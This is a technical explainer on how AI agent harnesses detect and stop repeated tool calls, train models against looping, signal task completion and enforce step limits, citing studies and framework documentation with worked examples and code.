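These results seem to contradict those of Chen and colleagues, who found that a record makes a repeat much less likely. Model size may explain part of the difference, since copying was weaker in the larger models of each family and Qwen3-8B is several times larger than any of them. The kind of call tested also matters. Gumaan made faulty calls by altering correct ones, so the model was unlikely to make them until it saw them, whereas Chen and colleagues studied calls that the agent had chosen itself and was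 already likely to make.

The two studies agreed when Gumaan let a model with half a billion parameters make its own mistakes on 24 tasks. When the harness kept failed attempts in the record, as usual, 31% of the model's failed calls were exact copies of earlier failures. When the harness deleted each failed attempt, the share rose to 80%, because the model returned to the context that had led to the mistake and made it again. Small models therefore do tend to copy repeated text, but removing the record altogether is worse. Nobody has shown that this tendency causes loops in large models.

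### Do repeats make runs fail?

In all six Qwen and Gemini models that Chen and colleagues compared, runs with a loop failed more often than runs without one. On average, 59.5% of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of the rest. The difference was largest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which failed in 47.6% of looping runs and 11.7% of the rest.

Repeats could cause some of these failures by using up turns, but a difficult task could also cause both looping and failure. The run lengths fit the second explanation. On average, Qwen3-8B's looping runs contained 6.5 exact repeats and were 10.5 actions longer than its other runs. About four of the extra actions were therefore not repeats, which suggests that the agent had more to do on these tasks or was already struggling with them.

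Training agents not to loop gives better evidence of whether looping causes failure. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way, its loop rate fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but its success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%. Most of its failures must have had other causes. The same training raised the success rates of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B by about seven percentage points each, so repeats may do more harm to agents that could otherwise finish the task. All three agents also finished in far fewer steps after the training, so some of the gain may have come from other changes in their behavior.

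## What stops repeated calls?

A harness can block almost all repeated calls, but the model may keep requesting them. In experiments so far, only training has made an agent request far fewer repeats. Prompt rules, records of past calls and warnings are easier to add, but they have usually had much less effect.

### Rules and records in the context

The weakest remedy is an instruction in the prompt. KodeAgent's ReAct prompt includes the rule "Don't call the same tool with same args if it failed". This rule covers only failed calls, so an agent can repeat a successful search and get the same result three times without breaking it. The rule is also too strict, because it forbids retrying a call that failed during a brief outage.

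Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes a similar instruction in OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. Early versions of OpenDev's helper agent for exploring code read the same files repeatedly. Bui added stopping conditions to the helper's prompt, including a warning that rereading a file ends the exploration. Bui reports that this fixed the problem but gives no figures.

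The harness can also keep a list of past calls in the context, but Chen and colleagues found that this barely helped Qwen3-8B after context compression. The model still looped in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs with three kinds of summary that recorded past actions, compared with 57.3% with an ordinary summary. Most of these figures come from a single run of 300 tasks, so a gap of a few points could be chance. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a structured list of past actions did worst of the five compression methods tested. The agent looped in 64.4% of compressed runs, compared with 47.1% with an ordinary summary.

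Methods that preserve more of the original text did somewhat better. Retrieval memory, which fetches older parts of the history when they seem relevant, lowered Qwen3-8B's loop rate to 42.7%. The best of these methods had a loop rate of 37.0%, but it left the history uncut in more than half of the runs. Keeping the full history gave an even lower rate, 29.0%, so a developer with room in the context should probably do that before trying to write a better list.

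### How a harness detects a repeat

The remaining harness rules all depend on recognizing repeated calls. The usual method is to put each call in a standard form, turn it into a short key, count how often that key occurs among recent calls, and act when the count reaches a threshold.

```
recent = []                                # keys of the last W calls

function count_repeats(call, observation = ""):
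    args = to_json(call.arguments, sort_keys = true, compact = true)
    key = hash(call.tool + args + observation)
    recent.append(key)
    recent = last W items of recent
    return number of times key occurs in recent

if count_repeats(call) >= threshold:
    act()                                  # warn, block or finish
```

Sorting the arguments and removing extra spaces makes two versions of the same call identical. The hash turns text of any length into a short string that takes little space to store and is quick to compare. The harness keeps a window of only the last $W$ calls because an agent may have good reason to repeat an older one.

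*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states the strictest version of this rule. It detects a loop at step $t$ if any two calls within the window have the same hash:

$$\exists\, i < j \le t:\ \text{hash}(a_i) = \text{hash}(a_j)\ \text{ and }\ j - i \le W$$

This is a threshold of two, and whether it is too strict depends on the tools. For example, suppose an agent has to export sales data and report the file's name. It starts the export, checks on it three times, and searches twice for a help page that does not exist.

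| Turn | Call | Observation | Times this call has occurred | Times this call and observation have occurred together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `start_export("sales")` | Job 7 started | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | `job_status(7)` | Running, 40% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | `search("export format")` | No pages found | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | `job_status(7)` | Running, 80% | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | `search("export format")` | No pages found | 2 | 2 |
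| 6 | `job_status(7)` | Finished: sales.csv | 3 | 1 |

The second search is pointless, but the repeated status checks are polling, which means repeating a request until the result changes. The last check returns the file name the agent needs.

If the harness matches on the call alone with a threshold of two, it blocks the second search but also every status check after the first. Raising the threshold to three is worse here, because the pointless search now runs and the harness still blocks the important status check on turn 6.

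If the harness matches on the call and its observation together, with a threshold of two, it correctly flags only the second search in this example. But it can compare observations only after the call has run. That hardly matters for a search, but if the repeated call sends an email, the second copy has already gone out.

Matching on both can also penalize polling when the observations are less detailed. If `job_status` returned "Running" without a percentage, turns 2 and 4 would look like an exact repeat. A tool call such as `wait_for_job(7)` that returns only when the job ends would avoid this problem, because the agent would never have to poll.

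A developer can also choose the rule for each tool. Matching on the call alone suits actions that should happen only once, such as a payment, because the harness can block a second call before it runs. Matching on both the call and its result suits tools whose results change over time. If an agent runs a test suite after each edit, the harness could add the number of edits to the key, so that the same test command counts as new after every edit.

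### The thresholds in use

OpenDev detects repetition from the calls alone. According to Bui, it hashes each call's tool name and arguments, keeps the last 20 hashes, and acts when one of them has occurred three times. Bui added this rule after seeing agents repeat the same call, such as one to read a file that did not exist. The three calls need not be consecutive, so the rule as described would also catch an agent that runs the same tests three times with edits in between.

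Another problem with the paper's pseudocode is that it checks the highest count of any call in the window, rather than the count of the current call. Read literally, it would also interrupt a different call made just after a loop. The `count_repeats` function above avoids this by counting only the current key.

OpenHands' *agent stuck detector* documents a rule that allows more repeats and is on by default in that coding agent's harness. It flags a run after the same action has produced the same observation four times, or an error three times. It also flags two action-observation pairs that alternate for six cycles, which a rule for identical consecutive calls would miss. It compares the model's thought as well as the call, so an agent that words its thought differently each time could repeat a call without being flagged.

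At the other extreme, *ReTreVal* (HS, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) forces the agent to finish as soon as it makes the same call twice in a row. The system solves mathematics and general-knowledge problems with tools such as calculators and equation solvers. It counts two calls as the same if they share a tool name and the first 80 characters of input. Stopping at the first repeat is reasonable for a calculator, which always returns the same result for the same input. The 80-character cutoff is riskier, because two long expressions may differ only after that point.

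KodeAgent's second agent, which is built on structured calls, has a duplicate blocker that compares the tool's name and the exact text of the arguments, and a separate loop detector that compares only tool names. If the agent makes one call per turn, the detector by default warns it at the third consecutive call to the same tool, warns it more strongly at the fourth, and ends the run at the fifth. Five searches in a row would end the run even if each was different. Near-duplicates are more common in successful runs than in failed ones, so this looks like a poor default for research tasks.

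| Harness | What has to match | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDev, described by Bui | Tool and arguments | Third time in 20 calls | Skips the call and warns, then pauses for the user |
| OpenHands | Tool, arguments, thought and observation | Fourth time, or third if the result is an error | Flags the run as stuck and can halt it |
| ReTreVal, described by HS and colleagues | Tool and first 80 characters of input | Second time in a row | Forces a finish |
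| KodeAgent's blocker | Tool and exact argument text | Second time in the run | Returns the earlier result |
| KodeAgent's loop detector | Tool name | Third time in a row | Warns, then ends the run |

Parallel calls need one more rule. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, describes one in its documentation, *doom loop detection*. A call counts as a repeat only if the model saw the result of the earlier call and then tried the same thing again, so five identical calls in one turn count as one. Calls to other tools in between do not reset the count, but a change in the arguments does.

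### Warning the model

When a detector finds a repeated call, the mildest response is to add a warning to the context and let the model decide what to do next. The best result comes from *RADAgent* (Guo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), which describes an agent built to run a 16-step genetic analysis with an open-weight 30-billion-parameter model. When the model repeated an identical call, the harness added a warning to stop using tools and write the summary of the step. It gave this warning 14 times, and the loop ended in 12 cases. In the other two, the agent continued until it reached its limit of 200 tool calls.

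The warning ended the loop in 12 cases, and the step then succeeded in eight of them and failed in four. Three of the failures were on the same step, which assembles DNA sequences, and the warning never led to a success there. Perhaps the agent had an underlying problem on that step that ending the loop could not solve.

Guo and colleagues also replayed the loop with simulated models. One was programmed to repeat itself until it received a warning, and it stopped at the first one. Another was programmed to ignore warnings, and it ran to the limit. These replays confirm that the harness code works, but they don't show how a real model responds to warnings.

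It is also unclear how many of the 12 loops would have ended without a warning. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* describes a pilot study in which two models each tried to fix 30 Python bugs, with and without warnings. Without warnings, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the same call twice in a row only three times, and each time it moved on to a different call by itself. With three versions of the warning system, it moved on immediately in 19 of 26 cases. These numbers are too small to show that warnings did harm, but because of them the researchers decided to wait for a third identical call before stepping in.

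In one case in the pilot, a warning also seems to have delayed a sensible repair. A testing program was missing. The agent without warnings installed it, while the agent with warnings first tried to write code that didn't need it, and installed it only after more failures. A failed call is often a normal part of finding a bug, so a reminder after every failure can distract the agent from a good plan.

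The main experiment compared no help with four kinds of help, in 1,350 runs on 90 bug-fixing tasks. After a justified warning about an unproductive stretch of work, the agent made a real change of course in 62% to 91% of cases, depending on the setting. Short reminders led to such changes most often overall, ahead of longer guidance and advice from a second model. Yet the agent fixed about as many bugs with help as without it.

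Chen and colleagues found even less benefit on CodeGym. When stuck agents were given a reminder, the average run took 14.85 steps and the success rate was 23.7%, compared with 15.00 steps and 25.1% without it. The loop rate did not fall, but it is a poor measure of whether a reminder works, because a run that triggers one usually contains a repeat already.

They also tried a version of Reflexion, a method from 2023. As HS and colleagues describe it, the original has a model write a reflection after each failed attempt and keep it for the next one. In the CodeGym version, the model had to criticize its own behavior whenever it got stuck, before it acted again. This changed little, with runs taking 14.62 steps and 24.3% succeeding.

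These results may differ from RADAgent's because the agents had to do different things next. RADAgent's model often kept calling tools after it had finished the work, and the warning included exact instructions for stopping. An agent stuck in the middle of a CodeGym problem needs a new idea, and a reminder doesn't provide one.

### Blocking the call

A duplicate blocker returns the earlier result instead of running a repeated call, so it doesn't rely on the model to avoid repeats. KodeAgent's version returns a message containing a note that the model has already made this call, the earlier result, and the instruction "Use that result."

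Its blocker stores only successful results, so an agent may retry a call that failed. The library's ReAct prompt has the opposite rule, forbidding repeats of failed calls and allowing all others. The blocker's rule seems better for a tool that sometimes fails for reasons outside the agent's control. To prevent endless retries, the harness ends the run after three consecutive errors. But stored results never expire during a run, so in the export example the agent would read "Running, 40%" every time it checked.

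Chen and colleagues measured how often Qwen3-8B requested repeated calls and how often those calls ran, with and without a blocker. With the blocker on, an exact repeat ran in 5.7% of tasks, down from 57.3%. They do not explain why the figure is not zero. The model still requested a call it had already run in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. It made 4.77 such requests per task, down slightly from 5.29.

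The blocker hardly improved the runs. They averaged 14.71 steps and 25.3% succeeded, almost the same as without it. The blocker also saved no tokens, because the model still had to write every refused call and read the reply. The agent used 24,900 tokens per task with the blocker and 23,900 without it.

A blocker can therefore prevent harm outside the agent's context, such as a second payment or a hundred needless requests to a slow database. It does little to help a stuck agent find a new approach.

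Changing how the model picks its words did not reduce looping either. In Chen and colleagues' test, the loop rate rose from 57.3% to 65.7% with a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. A tool call has to reuse the tool's name and often the same numbers, so penalizing repeated tokens is an imprecise way to discourage repeated calls. Success also rose, to 29.0%, which is another sign that looping and failing are only weakly related.

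### Ending the run

If the agent ignores a warning, the harness can block the repeated call. In OpenDev, as Bui describes it, the harness first skips the call and adds a warning. If the agent makes the call again, the harness pauses and asks the user whether to allow it. Choosing "Allow" lets the call run once, and choosing "Break" sends the agent guidance on what to do instead. (In the paper's pseudocode, the harness goes straight to the pause.) Bui argues, correctly, that a model can ignore text but cannot get past a real halt. The user can also recognize legitimate polling, but has to be there to respond.

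An unattended agent needs an automatic stop. When Chen and colleagues ended each run as soon as the agent was stuck, runs became about two steps shorter, and success fell from 25.1% to 21.7%. With 300 tasks, this drop could be chance, but a drop is expected because some looping agents recover. In a larger sample, about 15% of Qwen3-8B's looping runs succeeded. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 52% did, so ending every run at its first repeat would lose many correct answers.

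Forcing an agent to finish should lose less than just stopping it, because the agent still returns an answer. When KodeAgent's loop detector ends a run, the harness by default makes one more model call to write an answer from the conversation so far. This suits an agent that has already found what it needs but keeps searching. An agent that has found nothing may produce an unsupported answer.

None of these detectors replaces a step limit. An agent that changes one word of its search each time can keep searching forever without repeating a call exactly. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, all 68 failures came from a repeated path in the code that had no strong limit.

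### Training on the agent's own loops

Training changes what the model requests. Chen and colleagues' method, DeLoop, uses the agent's own runs as training data, without requiring information about which runs solved the task.

The researchers first run the agent on training tasks and mark every exact repeat. Each repeat becomes the rejected action in a pair. The preferred action is the first later one in the same run that is not an exact repeat and differs from the rejected call. In the grid example from the last section, the rejected action is the repeated search for an unvisited server, and the preferred action is the agent's later call to mark that server as visited.

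In symbols, let $s_u = 1$ if step $u$ is an exact repeat and $0$ otherwise, and let $\kappa$ put a call in standard form, as before. For a repeat at step $t$, the pair is

$$y^- = a_t, \qquad y^+ = a_{t'}, \qquad t' = \min\{u > t : s_u = 0,\ \kappa(a_u) \ne \kappa(a_t)\}$$

The second condition rules out productive repeats as preferred actions. Without it, the preferred action could be the same call made later, when it returned something new, and the pair would train the model to prefer a piece of text to itself. If the agent never breaks out of the loop, there is no pair.

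The model then learns to favor $y^+$ over $y^-$ in the context $x$ that came just before the repeat. The training method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original. The first term measures how much more likely the preferred action has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected action. The factor $\beta$, which was 0.05 here, scales the difference between the two terms, and the function $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the first term rises relative to the second.

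The loss can fall even when the preferred action becomes less likely, as long as the log-probability of the rejected action falls faster. In one training run, the model mostly learned to avoid the rejected actions. The average log-probability of the preferred action went from −44.0 to −51.1, while that of the rejected action went from −40.6 to −132.6. The gap grew by 84.9, which $\beta$ scales to about 4.25. At that value, the loss is about 0.014, down from 0.69 at the start.

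The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 of these pairs, 83% of which came from failed runs. They also trained four other models on pairs from each model's own runs. The table gives results on CodeGym with context compression.

| Model | Loop rate before | Loop rate after | Success before | Success after | Steps before | Steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% | 6.1% | 25.1% | 25.9% | 15.0 | 4.7 |
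| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% | 12.3% | 45.1% | 52.3% | 15.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% | 12.9% | 37.7% | 44.8% | 13.5 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% | 26.0% | 49.7% | 55.3% | 19.2 | 15.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 19.4% | 17.5 | 5.7 |

Repeats drop sharply for every model. The drop also appears in requested calls, not just executed ones. Qwen3-8B requested a call it had already run in 13.6% of tasks, down from 69.8%. Adding the duplicate blocker to the trained model cut executed repeats further, to 1.3% of tasks.

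Compression had lowered the success rates of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B by about nine points each, and the method recovered about seven of those points for each model. The method also raised Qwen3-32B's success rate without compression, from 46.3% to 51.3%.

The model needs to see both which action was the repeat (the rejected action) and a reasonable alternative to it (the preferred action). When Qwen3-8B only imitated the preferred actions, its loop rate fell to 37.7%. When the researchers kept the rejected actions but replaced each preferred action with a random one from the same history, it fell to 41.9%. In a separate test, they trained the model on pairs of random actions from the agent's runs. The loop rate fell from 66.1% to 54.8% after one pass through these pairs, but rose to 69.5% when the training was as long as DeLoop's. With that same amount of training, about 1,000 real pairs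 brought it down to 9.4%.

A developer can also penalize repeats during reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues tested this with GRPO, a method that samples several attempts and reinforces those that score better than the group. Subtracting a penalty for every repeated step cut Qwen3-8B's loop rate to 15.0%, with 24.7% success. A single reward for the whole run left the loop rate at 47.3%, presumably because it does not identify the step at fault. The per-step penalty is a decent alternative, but it requires fresh runs throughout training, whereas the pairs can come from existing runs.

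### How far the training carries over

A model that has learned to avoid repeats in programming puzzles may still loop elsewhere. To broaden the training, Chen and colleagues added 4,635 pairs from other tasks to the CodeGym pairs. Some came from the household game ALFWorld, in its usual form and in a second harness called Open-AgentRL. The rest came from tasks in a computer terminal. On CodeGym, this version of Qwen3-8B looped in 10.1% of runs and succeeded in 30.3%, which is a better success rate than with CodeGym pairs alone. In four other environments, the results were uneven:

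| Environment | Loop rate before | Loop rate after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 55.2% | 27.6% | 37.3% | 38.1% |
| Open-AgentRL | 79.0% | 73.5% | 43.9% | 45.5% |
| AppWorld | 73.7% | 40.9% | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| ScienceWorld | 96.5% | 83.5% | 3.5% | 1.5% |

Each environment defines a repeat differently, so the rows are not comparable with one another. Open-AgentRL's loop rate hardly changed, even though the training included pairs from that harness. In ScienceWorld, the agent still looped in more than four out of five runs. Its success rates in ScienceWorld and AppWorld were so low from the start that they are of little use for judging whether the training helped.

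The training transferred much better to web research. On 830 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, the loop rate fell from 22.4% to 1.2% with no loss of accuracy, although none of the training pairs came from web searches. Even the version trained only on CodeGym pairs lowered the rate to 6.4%. There is no obvious rule for predicting where the training will transfer, so a developer would have to test it on their own tasks.

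The method also requires the ability to train the model. It was tested only on models with up to 32 billion parameters, so its benefit for much larger models is unknown.

### Looping less by doing less

An agent that answers immediately never repeats a call, so a lower loop rate can mean that the agent has got better at avoiding repeats, or only that it gives up sooner.

Chen and colleagues turn this into a simple inequality. After compression, the context may not show whether the agent has already taken some action. Let $\delta$ be the smallest chance that an action is a repeat, given what the agent can see, and let $W$ be the number of actions it takes after compression, leaving out looking at the task and handing in the answer. The agent should then expect at least $\delta\,\mathbb{E}[W]$ repeats per task. To keep the expected number at or below $\varepsilon$, it needs

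$$\mathbb{E}[W] \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

For example, if at least one action in ten is a repeat, an agent that averages no more than half a repeat per task can take only five actions per task at that rate. It can do more only by lowering the repeat rate, $\delta$, through better use of its record of past calls.

Some training settings produced this kind of inactivity. With a higher learning rate, Qwen3-8B's loop rate fell to 0.7%, the lowest in the study, but the model took only 1.6 steps per task and its success rate dropped to 19.3%.

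The standard version of DeLoop also acts less, and much of what it learned was to stop and answer. At 250 points where the untrained agent had looped, training cut the share of next steps that were repeats from 15.6% to 6.0% and raised the share that were final answers from 3.6% to 24.0%. The trained model was no more likely than the untrained one to choose the action that had broken the loop in the original run.

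Stopping early did not make the trained agent's answers worse, though. On the 164 of 300 tasks where it averaged four steps or fewer, it solved 30.1% of runs in 2.7 steps, while the untrained agent took 13.0 steps to solve the same share.

The trained agent also loops less when it keeps working. Between steps 6 and 10, 4.1% of its actions were exact repeats, compared with 22.3% before training. Among runs of 11 to 20 steps, the loop rate fell from 69.1% to 29.2%. These comparisons slightly overstate the improvement, because the tasks on which a trained agent continues may differ from the rest, but the gaps are too large for run length alone to explain.

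Productive repeats also fell, from 10.6% of steps to 5.8%. Because runs were much shorter, the number per task fell from about 1.6 to 0.3. When an earlier repeat had returned something new, the trained agent made the call again 36.1% of the time, down from 51.7%. A developer whose agent must wait for slow jobs should check that it still polls them after this training.

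## How does the loop decide that it is finished?

The harness has no direct way to check that a task is done, so it relies on a signal in the model's output. In most harnesses, the signal is either a call to a final-answer tool or a message that contains no tool call. If neither appears, a step limit ends the run.

### The two stopping signals

A loop that ends when the model sends a message without a tool call needs no extra tool or instructions. OpenAI's *Running agents*, the documentation for its Agents SDK (a library for building agents), describes such a loop. The harness runs any tool calls in the model's output and has the model continue, and the run ends when the model returns a final output instead.

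But a model can leave out the call for many reasons other than being finished. Suppose that in the third turn of the Colorado question, the model writes "Next I'll search for the High Plains" and forgets the call. The harness would return that sentence as the answer. It would do the same with a question to the user, a refusal or an empty response. According to *ReAct Agent*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) documentation for one of its agents, models sometimes announce a tool call and then don't make it. Some even talk about calling the final-answer tool without calling it.

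With a final-answer tool, only a call to that tool ends the run, so the harness can treat plain-text messages as remarks. It can still make mistakes, because it accepts whatever the model puts in the argument, including "I will look into this further", and misses a correct answer written as ordinary prose. A missed answer is usually easy to fix because the run is still going and the harness can ask the model to submit it, whereas a harness that mistakes a remark for the answer has already ended the run.

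A tool also lets the developer specify the format of the answer. For the elevation question, the schema could require two integers, `low_ft` and `high_ft`. A call with "it varies" in either field would fail validation, and the model would get an error message and another turn. In Hugging Face's smolagents code from late 2025, the built-in `final_answer` tool accepts any type of value, but a developer can replace it with a stricter tool of the same name. The argument can also be the name of something the harness has stored. If a tool has produced an image, the agent can submit `image.png` and the harness returns the image.

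All this depends on the model calling `final_answer`. If it stops without doing so, KodeAgent's harness can make one more model call to write a clean answer. This step is optional, and the documentation recommends it for models with up to 4 billion parameters, which may not use the tool reliably.

According to Bui, an OpenDev run can end when the model replies without a tool call or when it calls a completion tool. Before ending the run, the harness checks whether the agent's task list has incomplete items and whether a user message is waiting. If either is true, the run continues. This should catch an agent that stops halfway through its list to announce its next step, provided it has kept the list up to date. A run also ends when the agent uses up its turns or its allowance for recovering from errors.

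Sometimes the answer is the output of an ordinary tool, and having the model copy it wastes tokens and risks errors. In *Prevent last LLM call after tool calls*, a thread on LangChain's forum, eric-burel wanted an agent to return a tool's JSON without passing it back to the model. Someone suggested the `return_direct` setting, which makes the tool's output the answer. But eric-burel pointed out that the tool then always ends the loop, so the agent can't use it for an intermediate step. Letting the model flag any call as the last would be more flexible.

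### Inspect's `submit()` loop

The ReAct agent in Inspect, AISI's framework for testing AI systems, uses a loop built around a final-answer tool called `submit()`. If the model writes a message without a tool call, the harness adds a reply that begins "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement" and then asks the model to call `submit()` if it believes it has completed the task. Mentioning both continuing and submitting seems wise, because a reminder that mentioned only `submit()` might lead an agent that had merely forgotten a tool call to submit an unfinished answer.

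A developer can change this behavior with a setting called `on_continue`, which takes either a replacement message or a function. The function's return value determines what happens next:

| The function returns | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| `True` | Continues without adding a message |
| `False` | Ends the run |
| Text | Adds the text as a user message and continues |
| A new agent state | Continues from that state |

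Returning text from a function is easy to get wrong because the loop adds that text whether or not the model called a tool. It adds a fixed replacement message only after a turn without a tool call. A function that always returned "Please continue" would add that message after every tool result.

Developers can also switch the tool off with `submit=False`. The agent then ends by default when the model stops calling tools. A separate setting makes the harness retry a request a set number of times when a content filter has stopped the response.

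When an agent explicitly submits an answer, the harness can score it and let the agent try again. The agent gets one attempt by default, but a developer can allow more. In one of UK AISI's examples, an agent has three attempts at a hacking exercise. The harness scores each submission with the task's own scorer, and the agent continues if the answer is wrong. UK AISI compares this to an engineer who tries several fixes for a bug and runs the tests after each one.

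The comparison suits hacking exercises, where the answer is a hidden string that nobody could guess, but not questions with few possible answers. On a multiple-choice question with four options, an agent that guesses at random without repeating a guess has a 75% chance of being right within three attempts. So comparing scores from runs that allowed different numbers of attempts would be misleading. Also, a deployed agent often has no scorer to check its answers.

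If a model never calls `submit()`, the reminders could go on forever, so the run needs a separate limit. A limit on messages may not be enough, because Inspect can drop old messages when a conversation gets too long. UK AISI warns that this may keep the number of messages below the limit, and suggests limiting time or tokens instead. A harness that counts turns in its own variable, like the 20-line loop shown earlier, also avoids the problem.

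### Answers that arrive with other calls

If a model requests a search and submits its final answer in the same turn, it has written the answer before seeing the search result. A limit of one call per turn prevents this. A harness that allows parallel calls needs a separate rule. The tool-calling agent in smolagents requires the final answer to be the only call in its turn. If the model combines it with other calls, the model gets an error message with an instruction not to do so.

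The harness in Hugging Face's 2025 code, however, applies the rule too late to prevent side effects. For example, the model might call `refund(812)` and `final_answer("I have refunded order 812")` at once.

1. The harness starts both calls in parallel.
2. The final-answer tool returns its argument, which takes almost no time.
3. The harness finds that the answer came with another call and raises the error.
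4. The refund goes ahead anyway, because the error doesn't cancel calls that have already started.
5. The harness records the error, but it never reaches the lines that save the calls and their observations.

On the next turn, the model's context contains an error message saying that the calls should not have been combined, but no observation showing that the refund went through. If the model submits the answer alone, no harm is done. If it issues the refund first and answers afterwards, which would be a natural way to follow the error message, the customer may get two refunds.

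Hugging Face's documentation for version 1.26.0 still includes a setting for how many threads run parallel tool calls, but it doesn't specify whether the harness now checks for a final answer before running any of the calls. A developer whose tools have side effects should test this or turn off parallel calls in the model's API.

The safe order is to inspect the whole list first:

```
has_answer = any(call.tool == "final_answer" for call in calls)

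if has_answer and len(calls) > 1:
    for call in calls:
        context.append("Error: not run. Submit a final answer on its own.")
else:
    run(calls)
```

The harness could instead run the other calls, save their observations and refuse only the answer, which saves a turn. This is also safe for a refund, because the model can then read that the refund went through, but running a call without recording it would be dangerous.

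The code agent in smolagents has the opposite problem, because a call to `final_answer` stops the program that contains it. In the forum thread *How can I execute all generated code even when final_answer is called*, a developer reports that the model sometimes puts the call in the middle of its code, and that instructing it not to did not work reliably. When this happens, the user gets an answer but the remaining code never runs, even if it would have saved a file.

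The code agent also lacks an equivalent of the rule about answering alone, because the harness treats the whole program as one call. A program can therefore run a search and submit the results without the model reading them.

OpenAI's Agents SDK can lose results in a similar way. Its `stop_on_first_tool` setting uses the first tool result as the final answer. According to a blog post by Hashmi, if the model makes two parallel calls with this setting on, the SDK runs both to completion and discards the second result, but any side effects of the second call remain.

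### What happens at the step limit

Experiments can help set the step limit. Yao and colleagues chose seven turns for HotpotQA and five for FEVER because more turns did not improve the results. Almost all the runs that ended in a correct answer finished before the limit. Only 0.84% of them on HotpotQA took all seven turns, and only 1.33% on FEVER took all five.

They gained more from switching to a vote among many chains of thought when a run reached the limit. On HotpotQA, this fallback correctly answered nearly 8% of all questions. Voting alone answers only about a third of HotpotQA questions correctly, which suggests that about a quarter of the runs had reached the limit. On FEVER, the fallback raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. It can't help a run that finishes with a wrong answer, because it starts only when a run reaches the limit.

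Current frameworks usually do something simpler. The 20-line loop returns a fixed message, "No answer: step limit reached". A calling program can recognize this message but gets none of the agent's work.

According to OpenAI, the Agents SDK raises a `MaxTurnsExceeded` error when a run exceeds its `max_turns` setting. LangGraph, a library from the makers of LangChain, has a recursion limit with its own error. *When Agents Do Not Stop* cites a warning in LangChain's documentation that disabling the `max_iterations` setting in its older agent loop may cause an infinite loop.

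An error is hard to overlook, which is good when another program would otherwise act on half-finished work. But it can make that work difficult to recover. In the forum thread *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer reports that they could not retrieve the last tool result or any output after the error, and that trying one more round raised the same error. The JavaScript version of the SDK lets developers supply a handler for this case. In any framework, a developer can keep a separate log of observations that remains available after the error.

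When a smolagents run reaches the limit, the harness tries to save the work by sending the model the record of the run and asking for an answer, without offering any tools. It then uses whatever the model writes as the answer.

A forced answer is convenient, but the caller may not be able to tell it from an ordinary one, because the harness returns only the answer by default. A developer who sets `return_full_result` also gets a status, which in Hugging Face's 2025 code is `max_steps_error` after a forced answer and `success` otherwise. In that code, a forced answer also skips any checks the developer has written for final answers, although an agent that has run out of turns seems especially likely to give an unsupported one. If the last request to the model fails, the harness returns the text of the error as the answer.

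| Loop | Limit | What the caller gets |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct with fallback (2022) | 7 or 5 turns | The most common answer from many chains of thought |
| The 20-line loop | Set by the developer | A fixed message |
| OpenAI's Agents SDK | `max_turns` | An error |
| LangGraph | Recursion limit | An error |
| smolagents | `max_steps`, 20 by default | An answer written without tools |

A harness can also tell the model how many turns are left, so that the agent can finish in time. The 2025 smolagents code does this only in optional planning steps, where it supplies the number for the plan-update prompt.

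### Loops that have no limit

A loop may have no limit even if its framework offers one. *When Agents Do Not Stop* describes IAL-Scan, a program that searches source code, without running it, for loops that can keep calling a model or a tool with no effective limit. It reported 74 such loops in 6,549 projects. The researchers read the code and confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The other six had a limit that IAL-Scan missed, such as a framework's default or a counter outside the loop.

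One confirmed loop is in a project called Bisheng, in a function that sends requests to models from the Chinese company Moonshot. Simplified, it looks like this:

```
finish_reason = None
while finish_reason is None or finish_reason == "tool_calls":
    message, finish_reason = model(messages)
    for call in message.tool_calls:
        if call.name == "$web_search":
            messages.append(message)
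            messages.append(tool_message(call))
        else:
            break
return message
```

The `while` line checks the `finish_reason` in the model's response. If the model requests a web search, the function adds two messages to the context and calls the model again. It returns only when a response has a different `finish_reason`. This normally happens after one or two searches, but the function has no counter or timeout to guarantee it. The context grows with each search, so each request costs more.

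The `break` exits only the inner loop over the calls. If the model's first call is to any other tool, the function adds nothing to the context and sends the same messages again. If the model responded the same way each time, the function would run forever.

A step limit on the agent would not help here, because the agent's harness counts turns and treats the whole loop as a single request to the model. That turn would never end, so the count would never reach the limit.

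A second confirmed loop, in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, resembles Inspect's reminders. If the model returns neither text nor a tool call, the harness adds the message "Respond with a real output" and tries again, with no limit on retries. Retries of various kinds were the most common pattern, found in 17 of the 68 loops, followed by repeated tool calls in 16 and conversations between agents in 14.

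The 0.7% rate in this sample (47 of 6,549) can't be used to estimate how common the fault is among all agent projects. The sample contained only Python projects on GitHub that had at least one star and used one of eight frameworks, and it left out tutorials and isolated examples. IAL-Scan also misses cases. The researchers found seven more by checking what two other AI-based methods had reported, but they ran those methods only on the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, not on the other 6,285.

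The count also varies from run to run, because IAL-Scan uses a language model to discard weak candidates. Three runs on the same candidates kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops. A confirmed loop is only known to be able to run without end, and many may stop every time in practice because the model eventually gives the right signal.

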